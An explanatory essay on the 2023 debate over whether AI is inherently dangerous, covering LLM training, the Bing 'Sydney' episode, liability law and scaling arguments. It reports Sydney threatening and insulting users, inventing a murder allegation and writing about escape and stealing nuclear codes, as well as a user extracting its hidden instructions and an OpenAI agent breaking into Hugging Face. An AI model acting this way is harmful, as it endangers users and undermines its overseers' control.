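# Is AI inherently dangerous, and was releasing it a mistake? The 2023 debate and what followed

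## How the release of ChatGPT became a dispute about danger

Researchers had argued for years about whether artificial intelligence is inherently dangerous and whether the public should be allowed to use it. Most people had no reason to care until 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Within a year, some of the best-known scientists in the field were warning that its successors might end human life. Other equally well-known scientists thought this was fantasy. A third group complained that the argument drew attention away from the damage AI was already doing. These positions are easier to follow with a rough idea of what OpenAI had built and how well its engineers understood it.

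### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and that can then converse, write and program. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random when training begins. Software feeds the network passages from websites, books and computer code. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next, and the software shifts all the weights slightly to make the fragment that did come next more probable.

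The usual penalty for a guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct fragment. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The software repeats this over hundreds of billions of fragments. The network learns grammar, facts and manners to the extent that they improve its guesses, without anyone typing them in.

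A network at this stage imitates text well but works poorly as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI (2022) described the procedure in its launch announcement. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that estimates how highly people would rate a reply, and then adjusted the chatbot's weights so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

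This training fitted the model to the raters' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the company wanted. The raters liked long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT was wordy. OpenAI also conceded that the reinforcement stage had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

The developers cannot settle such matters by reading the program. The code is fairly short and they understand it well, but it only specifies how to train the model's weights and do arithmetic with them. The model's behaviour depends on the weights themselves. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights, and engineers chose none of them. A developer therefore cannot find the line that makes a model rude, as they could find the line that makes a payroll program print the wrong salary. Padhraic Smyth,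 a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray (2023) that researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns, but lack the tools to work out what the finished model can do. Developers mostly find out by trying it, but they cannot try everything, and small changes in wording matter. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

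### Forms of release

Releasing a model means making it usable outside the company that developed it, and different ways of doing this have very different consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a hosted service. Users sent messages over the internet, and the weights stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could filter the replies, change the model or switch it off.

A developer can instead admit only selected users, as Microsoft did with the waiting list for its Bing chatbot, or as Meta did in February 2023 when it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The third option is to publish the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the weights. Weights shared only with selected users can also become public, as happened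 when a copy of LLaMA leaked onto the open internet about a week after Meta announced it.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI called ChatGPT a free "research preview" and said in its announcement that the model sometimes produced plausible nonsense, complied with harmful requests or showed bias. The company also expected its content filter to miss some bad material and block some harmless material. It asked users to report problems and offered credits worth up to $500 in a contest for useful feedback. It described the release as a step in its policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early so that developers and society learn from each. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the chatbot an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

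Expectations inside OpenAI were low. According to a press account that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, staff bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. One million people signed up within five days.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever*. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. That total may count a person with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over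 number of ChatGPT users*, which cites OpenAI's own study of its methods. Even if the true number is much lower, people use ChatGPT on a scale that nobody at OpenAI had planned for in November 2022.

### Sydney

In ChatGPT's first two months, teachers worried about it more than anyone else did. The public argument about control began with a new version of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which included a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023.

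TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reported that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its confidential instructions, along with its internal code name, Sydney. When he asked for its opinion of him, the reply described him as "a threat to my security and privacy", according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Other testers who pointed out that the year was 2023 received messages insisting that it was 2022 and telling them to change their attitude, according to Fortune (2023).

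Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, had a conversation with Microsoft's chatbot that began with complaints about press coverage of its errors. He told WFAE (2023), a public radio station, that after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down, the replies included insults about his face, teeth, height and posture and a comparison to Hitler. The chatbot also generated a claim that evidence tied him to a murder in the 1990s.

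The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February and lasted two hours. Roose (2023) described it in his *New York Times* column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. Its reply included "I want to be free. I want to be independent." When he pressed further, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, in a message that a Microsoft filter appeared to delete moments later. About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot declared its love for him. Roose answered that he was happily married, and it replied, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." He tried to change the subject and got competent advice on buying a garden rake, but the chatbot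 then went back to professing its love.

Microsoft had already offered an explanation the day after that conversation, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could "confuse the model", and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. Two days later, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced limits of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, with the chatbot's memory of the conversation wiped after each session. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. In a later update, it told testers that it had raised the session limit to six exchanges and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

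The exchange is poor evidence that the chatbot had hidden wishes. Earlier in the conversation, Roose had asked whether there were any rules it would like to change, and it cheerfully said no. The dark material came only after he had introduced the Jungian premise and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible", and the chatbot included the disclaimer "this is not the real me". Roose then praised the result for its honesty and vulnerability. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared such exchanges to improvised theatre, and a program trained to continue text plausibly would tend to carry on whatever scene its user had begun. Roose himself thought the model might have been drawing on science fiction, and he pointed out that it could write about hacking but could not hack anything.

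The episode is much better evidence about how well Microsoft understood its chatbot. Microsoft (2023) stated that it had used state-of-the-art methods to find and reduce potential harms before release. There had also been some warning, since Fortune (2023) found that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. Yet Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love. The company's engineers presumably did not understand the fault either, because the first remedy only ended conversations before the model's tendencies could show and left those tendencies unchanged.

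People who already feared AI took the behaviour of the new chatbots as support for their fears. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of 22 February 2023, Aaronson reported an argument that his correspondents kept sending him. Users had talked ChatGPT into an "evil mode" despite all of OpenAI's RLHF, so there seemed little hope of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of catastrophe from AI for about two decades, criticised the developers in a post reproduced by the newsletter Everyday AI. He wrote that people used to assure him that sensible developers would never connect an AI to the internet once it showed signs of treating humans as threats, and that now they had decided it "would make a great search engine".

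Scott took the same facts as a reason to carry on. He said that conversations like Roose's were "impossible to discover in the lab", and both sides of the later argument about release start from this admission. If he was right, early release teaches developers things they could not learn otherwise, but it also means that they release products without knowing what those products will do.

### Three groups, two questions

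The people who took up the argument in 2023 fall roughly into three groups.

The extinction warners, including Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, hold that advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. People who had never heard of Yudkowsky took Hinton and Bengio seriously because the two had done much of the neural network research that made ChatGPT possible.

The sceptics regard that danger as unreal, remote or manageable by ordinary engineering. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he rejected their conclusion outright. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that any such danger would develop slowly enough for people to notice it and change course.

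Critics focused on present harms oppose current AI for bias, exploitation, false information and concentrated power, and they distrust talk of extinction. They include Timnit Gebru, who lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against discriminatory software. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders largely sided with this group in *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay that listed the group's grievances: racist policing, software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Schneier and Sanders also identified a faction whose members talked mainly about national security and competition with China, some from conviction and some for money.

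How dangerous AI is and whether releasing it was a mistake are separate questions, so people who disagreed about the danger could still agree that the release was a mistake. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, noticed this early. The "alignment" people, who feared extinction, and the "ethics" people, who feared bias and corporate greed, generally despised each other, but both were coming to believe that the public should not have the technology. He could follow the alignment group's reasoning that a more impressive system is a more dangerous one. He found it harder to see how a product could be both a glorified autocomplete and too frightening to release, and he suspected that this view reflected some contempt for ordinary users.

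A decent answer to him comes from Sameer Singh, another computer scientist at Irvine, who told Murray that the real danger lay in models that seem intelligent enough for people to use in critical work but are less reliable than they look. On this view, the danger comes from the models' defects, and a wide release increases it. Even intelligent people could overlook those defects if they were busy.

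Even people who agreed about the danger disagreed about release. Aaronson wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI disagreed with the demand to shut everything down, but that none of them called it paranoid or silly. He took the possibility of catastrophe seriously but still wanted the models in public use for now. A hundred million people had signed up, he knew of no deaths, and he worried that treating each sulky reply as a dangerous failure would teach the public to ignore better-founded alarms later. Some of the angry people Aaronson described accused OpenAI of secrecy, although most of those who wrote to him wished it had guarded its work as closely as the Manhattan Project. LeCun doubted the danger and favoured open weights.

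### Chronology, November 2022 to November 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- January 2023: ChatGPT reaches an estimated 100 million monthly users.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, its rival chatbot.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft presents the new Bing.
- 16 February 2023: The *New York Times* publishes Roose's column about Sydney.
- 17 February 2023: Microsoft limits the length of Bing conversations.
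- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA for approved researchers.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI introduces GPT-4, and Anthropic introduces Claude.
- 22 March 2023: An open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months.
- 29 March 2023: *TIME* publishes Yudkowsky's essay calling for a shutdown.
- 1 May 2023: News breaks that Hinton has resigned from Google.
- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of experts and public figures sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
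- 18 July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: Britain opens the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.

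## What it means to call a technology inherently dangerous

People who called AI inherently dangerous in 2023 could mean at least four things, and they often defended one claim with evidence for another.

People who warned that AI could cause human extinction mostly meant that a sufficiently powerful system would cause harm without being told to, even if its users were kind and sensible. They based this claim on an argument about the goals such a system would acquire.

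Other people meant that developers cannot separate a model's useful abilities from its harmful ones. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the money. The thief used the same lessons as everyone else, so the model has no separate hacking ability that the developer could delete.

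Calling a technology inherently dangerous can also mean only that serious risk remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, whatever the source of that risk. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "inherent". If a technology can cause harm without being directed to, or if its useful abilities can't be separated from its harmful ones, there is reason to expect such a risk, but neither fact proves it. A guard dog may bite without orders, but a good fence prevents most bites. A kitchen knife that cuts onions can also cut fingers, but few people worry about it.

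The remaining claim is that AI is dangerous now because companies are competing and the law is weak. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. This danger is real but not inherent, since a model with the same weights would be safer if its developer had another six months to test it. Governments can therefore reduce the danger with safety rules, agreements between rivals and lawsuits. If a system would escape control even without competition and under strong laws, those measures could at most delay the danger, and people would have to find a new way to make the system safe or decide not to build it.

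The distinction between inherent danger and danger that comes from conditions matters less in practice if nobody can change the conditions. Someone who thinks the competition is unstoppable may reasonably oppose a technology that would have been fine if developed more slowly. But whether the competition can be stopped depends on companies and governments, so studying neural networks will not settle it.

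### Abnormally dangerous activities

American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has a fairly exact version of the claim that some risks remain despite reasonable care. Normally the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even if they did take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability with rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.

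The test for dangerous activities is in section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow but that does not bind them. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a course handout, reproduces the text. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
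- It is "not one of common usage".

The handout illustrates the test with a farmer who burns off the dry straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about 10% of the time and do substantial damage. The wind picks up unexpectedly and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. A negligence claim would fail because the farmer was not careless, but the neighbour has a good case under section 20 unless burning straw is common practice in the area.

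The exception for common activities explains why careful drivers are not strictly liable for accidents. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes the drafters' reasoning that motorists impose risks on one another, whereas few people who live near a blasting site do any blasting themselves. The exception depends on how common an activity is, not on the nature of the activity, so only the first condition corresponds to inherent danger. If half the population trained frontier models, training would no longer fall in the legal category, even though it would be no safer.

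Simons also points out that the drafters removed a factor from the previous Restatement under which an activity's value to the community counted against strict liability. A court that followed the new version would not treat the usefulness of AI models as a reason to excuse their developers from strict liability.

### Weil's argument for including AI

Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI. He considers the common-usage condition clearly met, since training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources. He expects the risk condition to be controversial. He thinks the evidence supports the view that even with reasonable care, a highly significant risk of catastrophe may remain, either from misuse or from a system that acts against its developers' intentions. But he concedes that judges would not reach that result by applying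 existing doctrine mechanically, and that treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) doubts that care is enough, mainly because nobody yet knows what adequate care would be. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe. He argues that no comparable set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, short of a ban on models above some level of capability.

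Inherently dangerous technology creates a problem for negligence law. As Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the injured person would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and "don't build it" does not count. A developer could therefore escape liability because no known precaution would have worked, which is when the technology is most inherently dangerous. Strict liability would hold the developer responsible even then. It would also give developers a financial reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law mainly rewards them for adopting established ones.

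Lawsuits can't compensate anyone after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the company responsible. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial that causes each of them $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil admits that the jury would find the risk difficult to estimate, and that the scheme would deter little if developers expected no near misses before a catastrophe.

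### Objections

Ramakrishnan doubts that the doctrine would cover much misuse. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The drafters of section 20 took the same view of guns, attributing the danger to improper use rather than to the sale. So even if a model's abilities were impossible to separate, its developer could still fall outside the test, because a terrorist who uses the model is not taking reasonable care.

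*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes AI from dynamite, which is highly dangerous but does harm within predictable limits. AI's less predictable harms make it more worrying in the everyday sense and harder to fit into section 20, which covers only foreseeable risks.

Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the claim that building such models is uncommon. And he sees no clear line between abnormally dangerous abilities and others. A court that classified the ability to attack a power grid as abnormally dangerous would still have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code qualifies, and then the ability to find them in simple code.

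Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that strict liability would deprive people of some of AI's benefits. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse the question, even for the many people who needed the answer. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by blocking that answer. His reply seems right for everyday harms, though it is weaker when the possible harm is catastrophic. He prefers negligence law, with courts allowing juries to infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, and also wants regulation before harm occurs.

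Some proposals cover much less. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply the label only to systems that combine high generality, capability and autonomy. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would be strictly liable for events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill classes frontier development as ultra-hazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous, only when a model causes harm on that scale. Legislators could therefore pass it without deciding whether frontier development is inherently dangerous.

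In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) called for similar treatment after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The known loss, answers to a hacking test, was fairly benign, and section 20 would probably not cover it because nobody suffered physical harm. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is for now the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

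### Five technologies compared

| | Causes harm unprompted? | Useful and harmful abilities inseparable? | Serious risk after reasonable care? | Dangerous only in present conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | No: it has to be running in someone's hands | Yes: a chain that cuts wood cuts flesh | Some, mostly to the operator | No: it cuts the same way under any law |
| Dynamite | Rarely: old sticks can become unstable | Yes: the blast that breaks rock also throws it | Yes: careful blasting can still injure neighbours | No: licences prevent theft, not flying rubble |
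| Nuclear power station | Partly: fuel stays hot after shutdown and needs cooling | Yes: fission makes radioactive waste as well as heat | Disputed: accidents are rare but can be very large | Partly: Weil thinks strict regulation makes plants safe |
| ChatGPT in 2022 | Only through errors: it could do nothing but reply | Yes: fluent prose suits both letters and fraud | Modest: false answers survived OpenAI's training | Largely: much depended on hasty or trusting use |
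| Hypothetical superhuman system | Disputed: it depends on the system's goals | Probably: skill in curing disease would help in causing it | Yes, on present knowledge, according to Weil | No, if nobody could control it in any conditions |

Every row, including the chainsaw's, has a "yes" or "probably" for inseparable abilities, so inseparability alone is a poor reason to ban a technology. How much harm one person can do with it matters more. The main disagreement is about the superhuman system, which did not exist in 2023, and people argued about it using evidence from ChatGPT.

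### The released system and its successors

The danger of a released system is different from the danger of its successors. Aaronson's correspondents went from one to the other in their "evil mode" argument, asking, in his paraphrase, "then what hope do we have for GPT-6 or GPT-7?" Their evidence came from ChatGPT and the catastrophe they feared would come from its successors, yet one proposed remedy was to remove the existing models from public use.

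The same correspondents also treated two kinds of danger as one. They feared that future models might destroy the world on their own initiative, and asked whether, if not, the models would "cheerfully help some awful person build a biological warfare agent". Better control over a model's goals would address the first danger, but might do nothing about the second if the model obeyed any user.

Aaronson suggested that curiosity about AI should outweigh fear until its harm reached perhaps 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That is a reasonable standard for the ChatGPT of 2022, but it is little help in judging GPT-7, because a low death toll may only reflect the current model's limits. Aaronson partly recognised this, since he also wrote that AI safety problems might soon become much more serious.

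A fault in one model is a reason to worry about later models if it comes from a training method that developers keep using, although they may improve the method. Evidence that depends on a model's weakness is a poor guide to later models. In 2023, Bing's chatbot could only write about hacking, but by July 2026 an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face.

A person can therefore think that ChatGPT is harmless and that releasing it was a grave mistake. Many of Aaronson's correspondents were angry that OpenAI had set off an arms race with Google and others, and that complaint would stand even if ChatGPT had never harmed a user. Someone could just as consistently think that ChatGPT did harm and that OpenAI was right to release it, because people learned about the technology's faults while those faults still did fairly little damage.

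Liability law deals much better with harm from the released system than with harm the release causes indirectly. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model's weights. If terrorists modified the model to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil thinks no court could plausibly do so if Chinese laboratories learned from the model and caught up, OpenAI then hurried and took less care, and OpenAI's next system caused a disaster. He suggests that governments may need to regulate the publication of weights directly.

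## Whether AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told Mounk, a political scientist who hosts a podcast, that "it" meant artificial superintelligence, which ChatGPT was not. The extinction warning therefore depends on the premise that later AI systems will exceed people in the abilities that confer power, such as science, programming, planning and persuasion. Anyone who rejects this premise can ignore the rest of the argument, and many well-informed people did reject it in 2022 and 2023.

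### Stochastic parrots

Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots" in the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. They argued that a model strings words together according to how people have combined them before, without attaching any meaning to them. Many sceptics concluded that a bigger model would be more fluent but would still not understand its words.

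Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, offered some evidence for the comparison in an essay that Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years. Pinker inferred that the human mind does not work like GPT-3. More important for judging danger, he treated the usefulness of larger models as a separate engineering question and conceded that a machine can outdo a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do.

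*GPT-4*, a wiki page of extracts from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, reproduces a story in which he makes the same point. A future GPT kills everyone, and alien archaeologists later establish that it was only matching patterns in what it had read about Caesar and Alexander the Great, but humanity is still dead.

Mathematics is a good test of whether models can do more than repeat their sources, because nobody can copy a proof that does not exist. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, and guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer has checked every step. An internal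 OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Critics can still call this recombination, but only in a sense that also covers the work of human mathematicians.

### LeCun's objection

LeCun doubts language models because of what text leaves out. In an interview with Griffiths (2023) before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he said that they lacked "essential components" for human-level intelligence and could not plan, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years. He has since left Meta to build world models, programs that predict what will happen in their physical surroundings and what their own actions would change. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he still considers language models a dead end.

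Yann LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports his calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments on which models train. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and treats them as equal.

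The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes give the child no new information. People who are blind from birth receive no visual data and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Developers also train their leading models on images, so a limit that applies only to text would not stop them.

LeCun has a better case about physical skill. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, according to IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*. He added that nobody had built a car that can drive itself in all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero also maintain that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times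 its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. But language models have made some progress on physical tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid robot, and its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reports that the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

LeCun's view of language models does not lead him to deny that AI will surpass people. He told Griffiths that engineers would gradually make their systems "smarter and smarter", and he now hopes to supply the missing component himself. He disagrees with those who warn of extinction mainly about what goals such machines would have.

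### Pinker on intelligence

Pinker goes further than LeCun and doubts that "superintelligence" means anything. In the essay on Aaronson's blog, he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A strategy that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and predicted "just better and better gadgets" instead of an all-powerful machine.

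Aaronson replied with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Starting from the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in a few hours, and in a year it would do a thousand years of thinking. Together with sped-up copies of other great minds, it would soon dominate intellectual life, however one defines intelligence.

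Pinker answered that speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If the number of possible theories doubles with each extra bit needed to state them, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But Aaronson had assumed that the simulated Einstein would share the original's talent for ignoring hopeless theories, so it would not be searching blindly.

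Pinker also made the stronger argument that scientists must build accelerators and wait for clinical trials, so "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." If experiments take half the time in a field and thinking takes the other half, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the rate of discovery. This limit matters a great deal in medicine but hardly applies to mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many results immediately. AI has made some of its most striking advances in those two fields.

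The warnings that AI could cause human extinction do not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. A reader who replied to *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed with its author that AI systems have no general factor of intelligence apart from the amount of computation they use. But the reader thought the argument for runaway progress was only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. That seems right, because a machine that was better than people at strategy, programming and persuasion would be worrying even if nobody could combine its abilities into one score.

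### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and compared his refusal to a duellist firing into the ground. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most extinction scenarios were preposterous. His arguments included the one from 2022, that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

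Alexander answered on 6 October. His main, deliberately simple argument was that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people.

He then argued that "more intelligent" has meaning beyond human IQ tests. Psychologists have found a general factor behind the mental abilities of rats, and studies of primates and birds point to something similar across species. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

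The animal studies are a fair reply to Pinker, who had written in a second essay for Aaronson's blog that general intelligence measures differences among humans and is "completely irrelevant to AI". The evidence from AI models is weaker. Each generation of GPT had more computing power and data, so its abilities could all have improved together even if they had nothing else in common. Cars made in 2020 have better brakes, engines and radios than cars made in 1960, but nobody explains this with a general factor of car quality. However, Alexander's argument only requires that the abilities improve together, which they have.

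On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It began with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had co-written in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the most likely year, which was only about six weeks away. This was a little unfair, because the passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. He also acknowledged that the forecast's median dates were later.

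Pinker did not give way on intelligence. In Robbins's (2026) satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a fictional Ayn Rand gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and takes off half a point for needing fifty pages to do it. She declares him the winner, but complains that the public "has little idea what the quarrel is about".

### Whether progress will level off

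Alexander conceded that improvement would level off eventually, but he said no one had a good argument that it would do so at a particular level, such as just below human ability. LeCun told Griffiths that every exponential process eventually saturates, but he admitted that he did not know when AI progress would.

A standard formula for growth that levels off shows why it is so hard to tell:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

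Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and t₀ is when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Measurements from that period reveal k, but they fit a low ceiling reached soon about as well as a high ceiling reached later. The early data therefore cannot help sceptics show that a limit is near or help those who warn of extinction rule one out.

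Some sceptics instead asked whether developers might run short of a resource they needed. In *Will scaling work?* (2024), a dialogue by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a character called Skeptic warns that developers will run out of good text within a year. If LeCun's figures are right, text did become scarce. Models kept improving anyway, partly because developers used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

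### Predictions and results

Several sceptics made predictions specific enough to test. In 2022, Alexander and the psychologist Gary Marcus were arguing about questions that GPT-3 could not answer reliably, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that it had no information about noon. Pinker expected later models to improve, but doubted that the improvement would be exponential.

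The clearest evidence against that doubt comes from software. In 2025 the research group METR estimated that the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2023, LeCun told Griffiths that it was hard to keep the best AI system running for an hour without a crash. Three years later, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

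AI has also caught up with people at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate comparison that summer, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

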